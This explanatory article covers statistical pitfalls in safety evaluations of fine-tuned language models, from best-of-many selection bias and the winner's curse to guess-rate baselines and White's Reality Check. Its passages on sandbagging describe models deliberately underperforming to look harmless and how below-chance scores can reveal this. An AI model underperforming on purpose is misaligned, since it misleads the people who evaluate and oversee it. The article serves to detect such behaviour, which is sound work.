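# Testing whether the best of many fine-tuned variants beats chance on a safety evaluation

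## What goes wrong when the best of many variants is reported?

A safety evaluation is a fixed set of test cases used to measure how often a language model behaves acceptably, for instance by refusing to help with a dangerous request. Developers use such evaluations to compare versions of a model, and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialized set of examples) makes new versions easy to produce. Each change to the training data or the learning rate produces a new version, and each checkpoint (a saved state of the model partway through training) is another. A developer who scores them all and publishes the best score has selected partly for safety and partly for luck. Statistical tests, of which White's Reality Check (2000) is the best known, can estimate how much of that score luck could explain.

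Fine-tuning a single model can produce many results to choose from. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracks Llama-8B, an open model from Meta, through fine-tuning on three datasets, with several training settings and repeated passes through the data. The results also depended on the benchmark. After training on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's rate of harmful answers ended well below the base model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on a part of BeaverTails. The study averages over its training settings instead of picking the best one. A developer who picked the best result across datasets, settings, checkpoints and benchmarks would have many chances to find a favorable one.

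### Forty variants and 400 items

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model at five learning rates and saves eight checkpoints from each run, which makes 40 candidates. The developer gives each candidate the same 400 test prompts and marks every response pass or fail.

Each of the 40 candidates is a *variant*; in another search a variant might be a prompt or the output of a training recipe. The *baseline* is whatever the variants are meant to beat, here the model before fine-tuning, though a fixed prompt or a required score could serve too. The *family* contains every variant that the developer scored and could have picked, including the ones that went in the bin. An *item* is one of the 400 test cases. The results fit in a table with a row for each item and a column for each variant, the layout that Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use for public leaderboards of language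 models. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, part of it might look like this:

| Item | Baseline | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | … | Variant 17 | … | Variant 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 | … | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … | 1 | … | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | … | 1 | … | 1 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 400 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | 0 | … | 1 |
| Score | 80.0% | 79.25% | 81.5% | … | 84.25% | … | 78.5% |
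| Gain (points) | | −0.75 | +1.5 | … | +4.25 | … | −1.5 |

A variant's *gain* is its score minus the baseline's score on the same items. Variant 17 passes 337 items and the baseline passes 320, so variant 17's gain is 4.25 percentage points, the largest in the family.

The 400 items are a sample from the larger set of prompts the developer could have written, and another 400 would have given somewhat different scores. The *standard error* measures how much a score typically varies between such samples. For pass/fail items, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of items. A variant that truly passes 80% of such prompts therefore has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 points. The usual error bar is a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If the sampling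 were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

This interval uses a normal approximation, which describes an average well only when there are enough items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the approximation below a few hundred items. Four hundred items with an 80% pass rate are probably enough. The approximation is less reliable for a model that passes 99% of them, because its score then depends on about four failures.

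Miller recommends computing the standard error of a gain from the item-by-item differences, each of which is +1, 0 or −1. If variant 17 passes 37 items that the baseline fails, and fails 20 that the baseline passes, the standard error of its gain is about 1.9 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 2.7. The paired figure is smaller because the two models tend to fail the same hard items. To keep the arithmetic simple, though, the next few paragraphs take the baseline's true pass rate as exactly 80%, so that all the noise in a gain comes from the variant's score.

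### How far luck lifts the best score

The *null hypothesis*, the assumption under test, is that no variant in the family is truly better than the baseline. In the simplest case, fine-tuning left the true pass rate unchanged at 80% for all 40 variants. Their measured scores still scatter around 80% with a standard error of 2 points, and the developer reports the highest one.

That distance depends on the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution, which has no simple exact formula. A lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.16 standard deviations for n = 40. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which also comes to 2.16. For equally good candidates, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) multiplies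 this number by the standard deviation of the noise. The expected best of 40 independent scores is therefore 80 + 2.16 × 2, or about 84.3%. Variant 17's 84.25% is almost exactly the best score expected from 40 identical models.

| Variants, all truly at 80% | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Expected best score on 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1% |
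| 20 | 1.87 | 83.7% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 84.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.0% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 85.5% |

The first ten variants raise the expected best score by about 3 points, and the next 190 add less than 2.5, so having tried only a few variants is a weaker excuse than it might seem. Adding items reduces the inflation slowly. Quadrupling them to 1,600 halves the standard error and lowers the expected best score of 40 variants to about 82.2%. Small evaluations are riskier. With 36 items and a true pass rate of 80%, a single score has a standard error of 6.7 points. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training models by reinforcement learning, recalls a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500.

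These figures assume that the 40 scores vary independently, so they are too pessimistic for checkpoints from the same few runs. Such checkpoints share much of their chance variation, as do any variants scored on the same items. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, found markedly less overstatement when candidates shared items than when each had its own.

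### Forty chances at a false success

The same problem affects significance tests. A *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. (It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.) For variant 17 alone, the p-value is the chance of passing 337 or more items if its true pass rate is 80%, which is a little under 2%. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. Rejecting it for variant 17 would be sound if the developer had singled out that variant before seeing any scores.

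But the developer tested 40 variants. If every variant has a true pass rate of 80% and the 40 tests are independent, each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant improvement. The probability that all 40 do so is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore about 87%, and on average two of the 40 variants will look significantly better than the baseline. Even with 14 variants, the chance of at least one false positive is above one half.

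The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of declaring at least one variant better when it is not. The oldest way to keep it to 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 40 variants then needs a p-value of 0.125% or lower, which takes a score of about 86%. The correction works regardless of how the variants are related, but it is too strict when they are similar.

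Variant 17 falls well short of that. If 40 independent variants each had a true pass rate of 80%, the best of them would score at least 84.25% about half the time. A result of 337 passes therefore has a p-value below 2% for a single variant, but a probability of about one half for the best of the family.

### Why the winner's error bar misleads

The *winner's curse* is the tendency of the best score among many variants to overstate the true performance of the variant that earned it. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Decision theorists call a closely related effect the optimizer's curse, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to Smith and Winkler in 2006.

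Selecting the best variant can make a sound measurement misleading. Variant 17 answered the same prompts under the same rules as the others, and its score is right on average over repeated samples of items. But the developer singles it out only in the samples where it scores highest, which are disproportionately those where its errors ran upward. Xu and colleagues describe this as a selection effect "that no single-model standard error can capture". The ordinary error bar measures how much one variant's score would vary from sample to sample and doesn't account for that variant being chosen over 39 others.

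In the running case, variant 17's 95% interval runs from about 80.7% to 87.8%, which appears to rule out a true rate of 80%. But if all 40 variants have a true pass rate of 80%, an interval of 1.96 standard errors around the highest score contains 80% only when none of the 40 scores is more than 1.96 standard errors above 80%. The probability of that is 0.975⁴⁰, or 36%, so the winner's nominal 95% interval misses the true rate nearly two times in three.

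The problem gets worse with more candidates. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 100 equally good candidates 2,000 times and drew an ordinary 90% interval around each winner. Fewer than 1% of the intervals contained the winner's true value. When they made one candidate truly better than the rest by 3.5 standard errors, coverage rose to 78%, and with a lead of 7 standard errors it reached 89%, close to the nominal 90%. An obvious winner needs hardly any correction because luck has little effect on which candidate wins. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, likewise note that the bias is worst when there are many close competitors. Checkpoints a few hundred training steps apart will often be that close.

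Real variants do differ somewhat, so a winner's lead usually reflects both merit and luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the winner's score overstates its true value, in a setting where a system repeatedly proposes changes to itself and keeps the one that measures best. With normally distributed effects and noise, the overstatement is (1 − h²)σκ, where σ is the spread of the measured scores, κ is the expected maximum of standard normal draws (2.16 for 40 candidates) and h² is the share of the scores' variance that reflects true differences. Suppose the 40 variants' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the noise. Then h² is one half and σ is about 2.8 points. The winner's score is about 6 points above the family's average, while its true pass rate is about 3 points above, so the improvement is real but the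 developer announces one twice as large.

Even a single variant's score can be inflated if the developer reports it only when it beats the baseline. The same study considers a change that truly makes things worse by one standard error. When such a change measures as an improvement, its score is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. On 400 items, a variant with a true pass rate of 78% would beat an 80% baseline about one time in six, and its score in those cases would be about 3 points too high on average.

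Xu and colleagues point out that the bias persists even on private benchmarks, where nobody could have trained on the answers, because it comes from sampling noise.

### Rebuilding luck from the data

To judge a best score, a developer needs to know how the best score is distributed when the variants differ only by luck. The calculation above used the normal distribution and assumed that the variants are independent, which real variants are not. Two general techniques estimate the best score's distribution from the table of results instead.

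The *bootstrap* treats the observed items as a stand-in for the larger set they came from. A computer draws 400 items from the table at random, with replacement, so some items repeat and others are left out, and then recomputes the quantity of interest. Thousands of repetitions show how much that quantity varies from sample to sample. Because the computer draws whole rows, each drawn item includes the results of all 40 variants, which preserves any resemblance between variants. The largest of 40 related gains is complicated enough to call for the bootstrap. Miller reserves the method for complicated sampling schemes or estimators and considers it unnecessary for a plain average, where the standard error formula is enough.

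A *permutation test* rearranges the data in ways that would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true. Variant 17 and the baseline disagree on 57 items, and variant 17 does better on 37 of them. If the two models were interchangeable, each disagreement could as easily have gone the other way, so we can swap the two models' results on any item (a *sign flip*). The swapped data then have the same joint distribution as the originals, a property called *exchangeability*. The p-value is the share of all possible rearrangements in which variant 17 does at least as well as it actually did. This is the chance of getting 37 or more heads in 57 tosses of a fair coin, about 1.7%. Like the earlier figure of just under 2%, it is valid for a single variant chosen in advance but not for the best of 40.

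A developer can test the whole family at once by calculating how high the best score would be by chance alone. The best score is evidence that at least one variant beats the baseline only if a score that high would rarely occur by chance. For 40 independent variants on these 400 items, that threshold is about 86%.

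## What does "chance" mean on a safety evaluation?

In the p-value calculations for variant 17, "chance" meant that the variant was no better than the original model and scored high by luck. A developer who claims that a model "beats chance" may mean something else, such as that it does better than picking answers at random. Each meaning is a separate null hypothesis, and the data can overwhelmingly refute one even when another is true. Four of these hypotheses matter for fine-tuned variants.

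| Null hypothesis | Assumption | What the developer shuffles | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | No variant's answers carry information about the answer key | The correct answer to each item | At least one variant does better than guessing |
| No improvement | No variant is better than the original model | The original's and the variants' results on each item | At least one variant beats the original |
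| Equal variants | All variants are equally good | The variants' results on each item, among the variants | The variants differ in quality |
| No recipe effect | The fine-tuning recipe changes nothing beyond the variation between random training runs | Recipe labels, among whole training runs | The recipe itself changes the score |

### Shuffling the answer key

Guessing has a definite score only when the items offer a fixed list of options. A model that picks uniformly among m options gets 1/m of the items right on average, which is 25% on a four-option test. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, show that this holds even if the answer key contains far more As than Bs, because a uniform guess is equally likely to match any letter.

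"Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning" argues that a developer who tries t prompts and keeps the best should compare it with the best of t random guessers. If F(k − 1) is the probability that one guesser gets fewer than k items right, the best of t independent guessers gets at least k right with probability 1 − F(k − 1)^t. Suppose the best of 40 variants gets 118 of 400 four-option items right, or 29.5%. One guesser does at least that well about 2% of the time, but the best of 40 guessers does so about 60% of the time.

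The correction matters most on small tests. Yauney and Mimno gave six language models up to 200 different prompts on each of 16 tasks, none with more than 200 items. The best prompt beat the expected score of a single random guesser in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255 (22%), it scored below the expected best score among as many random guessers as there were prompts.

The formula treats the guessers as independent, which fine-tuned variants are not. A developer can avoid the assumption by leaving the variants' answers alone and shuffling the answer key:

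1. Record which option each variant chose on each item.
2. For every item, draw a new correct option at random, giving each of the four a probability of 1/4. Score all 40 variants against this one new key.
3. Write down the highest of the 40 scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 9,999. The p-value is (1 + b)/10,000, where b counts the redrawn keys on which the best score was at least as high as the real one.

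All the variants must be scored against the same key in each redraw. Suppose the 40 variants are identical copies of one model. With a shared key, they all get the same score, so the best score averages 25%, as it should for a single guesser. If each copy had its own key, the copies would act as 40 independent guessers. Their best score would average about 29.7%, and the developer would be held to a chance level that is unfairly high.

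The test is exact (its false-positive rate stays at or below 5% for any number of items) if the developer put each item's options in random order and showed every variant the same order. Each correct letter is then equally likely to be A, B, C or D. If the variants' answers carry no information about the correct letters, the real key is one more random draw, and the real best score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the best scores from the redrawn keys.

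The statistician Ronald Fisher used the same logic in the Lady Tasting Tea experiment, which he described in 1935. The null hypothesis was that a lady could not tell whether the tea or the milk had gone into a cup first. Fisher's design had four cups of each kind, served in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so a lady without the ability sorts them all correctly with probability 1/70. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) stresses that the reasoning depends on the experimenter's randomization and not on how the lady makes her choices.

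How a model guesses doesn't affect its expected score against a uniformly redrawn key. A model that always answers A matches such a key on a quarter of the items on average, like any other guesser. But the comparison can mislead if the options stay in the order the benchmark's author typed them. If 32% of the correct answers are A, the always-A model scores 32%, which would look like knowledge when compared with uniformly redrawn keys.

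Real models can favor one letter this strongly. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told Llama-3-8B to underperform on a ten-option test, and it picked option E about half the time. With the options rotated at random, it scored 72.1% on items whose correct answer was E and 4.3% on items whose correct answer was A.

If the developer can't rerun the test with random option order, shuffling the existing answer key among the items is a partial remedy. The always-A model scores 32% on every shuffle, the same as its real score, so that score no longer stands out. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) studies a test for classifiers that also permutes the labels in the data. With an answer key, though, the test is exact only if any item's letter could equally well have belonged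 to any other item, and nobody randomized the key to ensure this.

### Why fine-tuned variants usually beat guessing

A fine-tuned model normally keeps most of the original model's ability. Suppose the original gets 60% on a 400-item, four-option test where the correct answer is also the safe one, and fine-tuning leaves its true accuracy unchanged. The 40 variants will score between roughly 55% and 65%. Even the worst of them is about 14 standard errors above 25%, so the answer-key shuffle gives its smallest possible p-value, 1 in 10,000. That p-value is correct, but it reflects ability that the original model already had.

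Guessing is a sensible null hypothesis when a model scores near the guess rate, as Yauney and Mimno's small models often did on hard tasks. But to credit the fine-tuning with an improvement, the developer has to test the hypothesis that there was none, for instance by using sign flips to compare each variant with the original model on the same items. In the example, the best score of 65% would then be recognizable as the score of the luckiest of 40 models that are no better than the original.

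On some safety tests, the developer wants a score near the guess rate. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Researchers use it to evaluate *unlearning*, which is fine-tuning meant to remove such knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) treats a lower score on the biology part, WMDP-Bio, as more successful forgetting and gives 25% as the chance level. The best of 40 unlearned variants is then the one with the lowest score, and luck lowers that score rather than raising it. Failing to reject the hypothesis that this variant is guessing doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a few hundred questions can't reliably distinguish a true accuracy of 27% from 25%.

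The floor for WMDP-Cyber, the computer security part, is somewhat higher than 25%. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a hand check of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions, which found that 20 test harmless knowledge. A model that lost all its dangerous knowledge but kept its original 58% accuracy on those 20 would score (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128, or about 30%. Many other questions may not depend on the material that unlearning is supposed to remove. *SHRED* (2026) searched the benchmark's hazardous texts for keywords from each correct answer and found a match for only 46.1% of the WMDP-Cyber questions, and some of those matches were coincidental.

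A question's wording can also give away the answer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 21 WMDP-Cyber questions on which an attack had raised accuracy after unlearning, and found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of them. A model could pick the longest option without knowing anything about hacking, and the answer-key shuffle would still rightly reject guessing, because the model's answers carry information about the key. A rejection is evidence of hazardous knowledge only if the questions can't be answered without it.

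### Refusal rates have no guess rate

Many safety evaluations ask for free text, so there is no list of options from which to compute a random-guessing baseline. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and a second language model judges whether each response fulfills the request. A model can get a refusal rate of 100% by refusing everything or 0% by complying with everything, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Deciding by coin toss would give a rate of about 50%, but there is no reason to treat that rate as chance rather than any other.

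Chance could be defined as the score of a model that produces meaningless text, though that score depends on the judge. Such text would help nobody commit a crime, so the model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that get what they ask for, should be zero, but a judge may still mark the text unsafe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes a version of Qwen-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, that was fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. It answered safety prompts with largely incoherent single-character replies, and the judge, Meta's Llama Guard, marked many of them unsafe.

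These evaluations therefore need a baseline, and the obvious one for a fine-tuned variant is the original model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used this baseline when running SORRY-Bench on small open models. It found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data made the models substantially more harmful in every case tested, which a comparison with a guess rate could not have shown.

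AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a different baseline: it compares chat systems with a reference system in twelve hazard categories. A system with less than half as many violating responses as the reference earns "Very Good", and one with 0.5 to 1.5 times as many earns "Good". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, fewer than 0.1% violating responses. A variant could earn "Very Good" just because the original model was already safe enough, so the grade can't show that fine-tuning helped.

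When the variants are prompts, a plain prompt can serve as the baseline. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models acting as agents would use software tools in forbidden ways, such as retrieving patient records. Each of six models was run under three system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's request): a neutral one, one with an added safety reminder, and one that encouraged tool use. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call varied across the prompts by 21 percentage points for the steadiest model and by 57 for the most sensitive. Without the neutral prompt's result, a reader couldn't tell how much of a good score came from the safety reminder.

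The paper's headline measure, the GAP rate, counts the runs in which a model refuses in words but makes the forbidden call anyway. A model that never refuses therefore has a GAP rate of 0%, and the paper warns against reading that as safety.

| Evaluation | Scoring | Guess rate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Four-option answers | 25% | Original model |
| WMDP-Cyber | Four-option answers | 25%, or about 30% allowing for harmless questions | Original model |
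| SORRY-Bench | Judged replies to unsafe requests | None | Original model |
| AILuminate | Judged replies to hazardous prompts | None | Reference system |
| GAP | Forbidden tool calls and refusals in text | None | Neutral system prompt |

### A lucky variant or a lucky training run

Suppose fine-tuning raised the true pass rate from the original model's 80% to 84% for all 40 variants. The developer could correctly say that fine-tuning made the model safer, but not that variant 17 is the best variant. The second claim requires rejecting the hypothesis that all the variants have the same true pass rate. To test that hypothesis, the developer shuffles each item's 40 pass/fail marks among the variants, recomputes the highest score, and repeats this many times. Shuffling doesn't change how many variants pass each item, so it preserves the items' difficulty.

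If the real best score stands out from the shuffled ones, the variants differ, but all 40 could still be worse than the original model, which this test doesn't use. One bad variant can also make the best score stand out. A broken checkpoint that fails every item lowers the family's average by about 2 points, and the shuffle spreads its failures over all 40 variants, so the best of the 39 ordinary checkpoints stands out more than it should. The shuffle also assumes any two variants are equally alike, which is doubtful when some are checkpoints from the same run.

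Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real*, compare models pair by pair instead. They compute intervals for all the differences on a benchmark at once, wide enough to control the family-wise error rate. As a check, they compared a model with itself, using different instruction wordings and option orders for each half. Their method produced a false winner 3.6% of the time, while a comparison that pooled the prompt settings did so 18.7% of the time. They also found that the better model can depend on the prompt setting. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no worked examples in the prompt and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Whether two variants are equal is therefore well defined only once the developer has fixed the prompt format.

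A claim about a recipe needs different data, because the same recipe produces a different model when the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training, changes. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model several times with identical data and settings, its rate of harmful answers was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 150 small models, the choice of pretraining data explained about half of the variance in how often the models failed, and differences between runs on the same data explained the rest.

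To test a recipe, the developer trains several models with it and several with a control recipe, then shuffles the recipe labels among the runs. With five runs of each, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.4%. With three runs of each it is 1/20, which only just reaches 5%, and with one run of each it is 1/2. Adding items or sampling more responses from one trained model makes each run's score more precise but doesn't add runs. *SHARD* (2026) resampled responses five times because retraining every model with several seeds was too expensive, and it acknowledges that resampling is no substitute. In the running example, the developer trained once at each of five learning rates, so the 16,000 pass/fail marks can't show that one learning rate is reliably safer than another.

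The control recipe determines what rejecting the null hypothesis means. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the same training questions, which led to much less harmful behavior than fine-tuning on the human-written answers. A developer who uses that control can separate the effect of new content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

### Scores below the guess rate

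A test that looks only for high scores misses models that score well below chance. On a four-option test with 400 items, a model that guesses at random gets about 100 right. A model that gets only 40 right is doing something systematic, and one explanation is that it recognizes the correct answers and avoids them. Psychologists use this reasoning to detect people who fake memory loss. Deliberate underperformance, called *sandbagging* in AI safety, could make a dangerous model look harmless.

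In a one-sided test, a score of 10% has a p-value close to 1, which a reader could easily take as a sign of ordinary ignorance. Looking only at the best of 40 variants also hides the problem, since a sandbagging variant won't have the highest score. The developer can catch such scores by recording the lowest score as well as the highest each time the answer key changes. The lowest of 40 independent guessers averages about 20.3% on 400 items, so a variant scoring 20% is not unusual. The lowest score is 18.5% or below in only about 5% of such groups of 40. A developer who tests both ends can keep the total false-positive rate at 5% by allowing 2.5% for each.

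Perhaps few models sandbag so crudely. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects, with 500 questions per subject, and tested each result against the 10% guess rate. None of the 12 results was significantly below it, and the lowest was 15.6%. When told instead to pick the least likely answer, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 2.4% in economics and Phi-3.5-mini scored 3.0% in two subjects. Those two models could therefore avoid the correct answers, but didn't when told only to underperform.

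A score below the guess rate isn't proof of sandbagging either. Cacioli lists other possible causes: following an instruction to answer wrongly, exploiting the structure of the options, and quirks of text generation. A model that favors one letter will score badly on a test whose key seldom uses it. Abstaining also lowers the score if the grader counts it as an error. When *Leak@k* (2025) added an "I don't know" option to WMDP-Bio, one unlearned model chose it 94.2% of the time, so it could get at most about 6% of the questions right. A developer who sees a very low score should check which options the model chose before concluding that it was sandbagging.

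If a sandbagging model still scores above the guess rate, detecting the sandbagging requires a baseline. In Cacioli's experiment, Llama-3-8B fell from 57.6% to 41.8% in psychology when told to underperform, still far above the 10% guess rate. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that underperformance is relative to a capability that may be unknown, so its sandbagging test gives each model only questions that the model answered correctly under plain conditions.

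## How does White's Reality Check work?

The econometrician Halbert White designed the Reality Check to test the hypothesis that no variant is better than the baseline. Economists have much the same problem as the developer with 40 checkpoints. They have only one history of stock prices, so they try model after model on the same data, which they call *data snooping*. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares the result to a newsletter scam. A swindler tells half of a large mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who received the correct forecast. After several months, a fairly large group has seen only correct predictions, and some of them might pay for more.

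In White's paper, the variants are forecasting models and the items are days, but he notes that the method applies directly to a held-out test set. For example, a researcher might have chosen a neural network's size by its score on such a set. The test resamples the data but keeps the models fixed, so the developer's result applies to these 40 checkpoints and not to the recipes that produced them.

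### The null hypothesis and its least favorable case

Let f_k be variant k's gain averaged over the n items, and E(f_k) its expected gain, meaning the gain it would show over the whole set of prompts that the items came from. The null hypothesis is

max E(f_k) ≤ 0,

where the maximum runs over all the variants in the family. The alternative is that at least one variant has a positive expected gain. If the evaluation counts harmful answers, so that lower is better, the developer subtracts the variant's rate from the baseline's, and a positive gain still means an improvement.

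Many situations satisfy this null hypothesis. All 40 variants might be exactly as good as the baseline, or 39 of them might be far worse. The best observed gain has a different distribution in each situation, but the developer needs a single distribution to compute a p-value. White uses the distribution that applies when every expected gain is exactly zero, which he describes as "least favorable to the alternative". Of all the situations the null hypothesis permits, this is the one in which a large gain is most likely to occur by chance.

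The reason takes one line of algebra. If no expected gain is above zero, then f_k is at most f_k − E(f_k) for every variant, and so

max √n·f_k ≤ max √n·(f_k − E(f_k)).

The right-hand side is the largest sampling error in the family, which equals the best gain when every expected gain is zero. If the largest sampling error exceeds a threshold only 5% of the time, then the best gain exceeds that threshold at most 5% of the time whenever the null hypothesis is true.

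White's Reality Check gives up some sensitivity. Corradi and Swanson (2011), in *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions*, point out that the false-positive rate equals the nominal 5% only when all the models match the baseline. It falls as the family includes more poor models. A 2005 refinement by Peter Hansen reduces this drawback.

To find the threshold, the developer needs to know the distribution of the largest sampling error. With many items, the errors √n·(f_k − E(f_k)) are approximately normal and usually correlated, and the distribution of the largest of several correlated normal variables has no simple formula. White gives two ways to approximate it. The first, the Monte Carlo Reality Check, estimates how the gains of every pair of variants vary together and then simulates normal variables with the same correlations. This requires estimating 820 variances and covariances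 for 40 variants, and about 6.7 million for the 3,654 models in White's own example. The second, the bootstrap, doesn't require estimating any of them. According to the lecture slides *The Reality Check and StepM Proceedure* (2014), only the bootstrap version is used in practice.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Subtract the baseline's result from each variant's result on every item, and average these differences to get each variant's mean gain, f_k.
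2. Compute V = max √n·f_k, the max statistic for the real data.
3. Draw n items at random, with replacement. Compute every variant's mean gain on these drawn items, and call it f*_k.
4. Subtract each variant's observed mean gain from its resampled one, and record the largest result: V* = max √n·(f*_k − f_k).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times. The p-value is the share of the B values of V* that are at least as large as V.

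White suggests 500 or 1,000 resamples. Computers are faster now, and Marchenko and Somov (2026) use 4,000 in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, where they apply the test to prompts for language models. The factor √n keeps the sampling errors on the same scale as the number of items grows, which matters for the theory. In any one evaluation it multiplies V and every V* equally, so leaving it out wouldn't change the p-value.

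In the running example, variant 17's gain of 4.25 points gives V = √400 × 0.0425 = 0.85. One resample of the 400 items might look like this:

| Variant | Observed gain (points) | Gain on the drawn items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | −1.25 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.50 | +4.00 | +2.50 |
| 17 | +4.25 | +5.50 | +1.25 |
| 40 | −1.50 | +0.50 | +2.00 |

If none of the other 36 variants has a difference above 2.50 points, this resample gives V* = 20 × 0.025 = 0.5, which is below 0.85. Variant 17 has the highest gain on the drawn items, but the maximum comes from variant 2 because its gain rose furthest above its observed value. Variant 40 comes close to that maximum even though it scored below the baseline on the real items.

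Suppose 230 of 1,000 resamples give a V* of 0.85 or more. The p-value is then 0.23, so the developer can't claim that any variant beats the baseline. This p-value can differ from the earlier estimate of about one half because that estimate assumed that the baseline's true pass rate was known and that the 40 scores were independent, and the Reality Check makes neither assumption.

White also extends the theory to smooth functions of several averages, such as the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average excess return by its volatility. A safety developer might want to measure the share of harmful answers among the requests a model did not refuse, which is one average divided by another. In each resample, the developer would recompute that ratio for the baseline and every variant. The rest of the procedure would stay the same.

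### Why subtract the observed gains?

Resampling treats the 400 observed items as the whole set of prompts, and on those items variant 17 is 4.25 points better than the baseline. Its resampled gains therefore scatter around 4.25, and about half of them are higher. Without the subtraction, V* would equal or exceed V in at least about half of the resamples, so the p-value would never fall much below 0.5, however good the variant was.

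The developer subtracts each variant's observed gain from its resampled gains, which centers them on zero, as in the least favorable case, without changing their spread. The resamples therefore show how large the best of 40 gains would be if every variant were exactly as good as the baseline but as noisy as in the real data. The developer doesn't adjust V, since it is the result being tested.

The subtraction also raises the resampled gains of variants that scored below the baseline. Variant 40's gains center on −1.5 before the subtraction and on zero after it, so the test treats the variant as if it were as good as the baseline and scored lower by chance. This follows from using the least favorable case, and it is why poor variants can make the test less sensitive.

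### Why use the same items for every variant?

If the forty variants are identical copies of one model, the test should use the same drawn items for all of them, just as the guessing test used a shared answer key. V* is then the same as it would be for a single variant. If each copy had its own draw, the test would penalize the developer for 39 tries they never made.

Real variants lie somewhere between copies and strangers, and the developer doesn't have to say where. Two checkpoints that fail the same prompts will rise and fall together whenever those prompts turn up more or less often in a resample. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, describe this as "implicitly accounting for the dependence structure", and contrast it with the Bonferroni correction, which has to allow for the worst possible dependence. (Their own stepwise method goes further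 and identifies additional winners after the first.)

The test also accounts for chance in the baseline's score. If the 400 items happen to include many that are unusually hard for the baseline, all 40 gains are too high. Each resample scores both the baseline and the variants on the drawn items, so V* reflects that shared error.

### Resampling days and resampling prompts

White's paper deals at length with a complication that most safety evaluations don't have. Economic data come in order, and what happens on one day can depend on the day before. Drawing days one at a time would break those links and could misstate how much an average varies. White therefore uses the *stationary bootstrap* of Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano, which draws runs of consecutive days. It starts on a random day. At each later step, it jumps to a new random day with probability q and otherwise takes the next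 day, so the runs average 1/q days.

With q = 1, every draw picks a prompt at random, and the method becomes the ordinary bootstrap. If the 400 prompts are independent of one another, their order in the file doesn't matter, and the developer can use the ordinary bootstrap.

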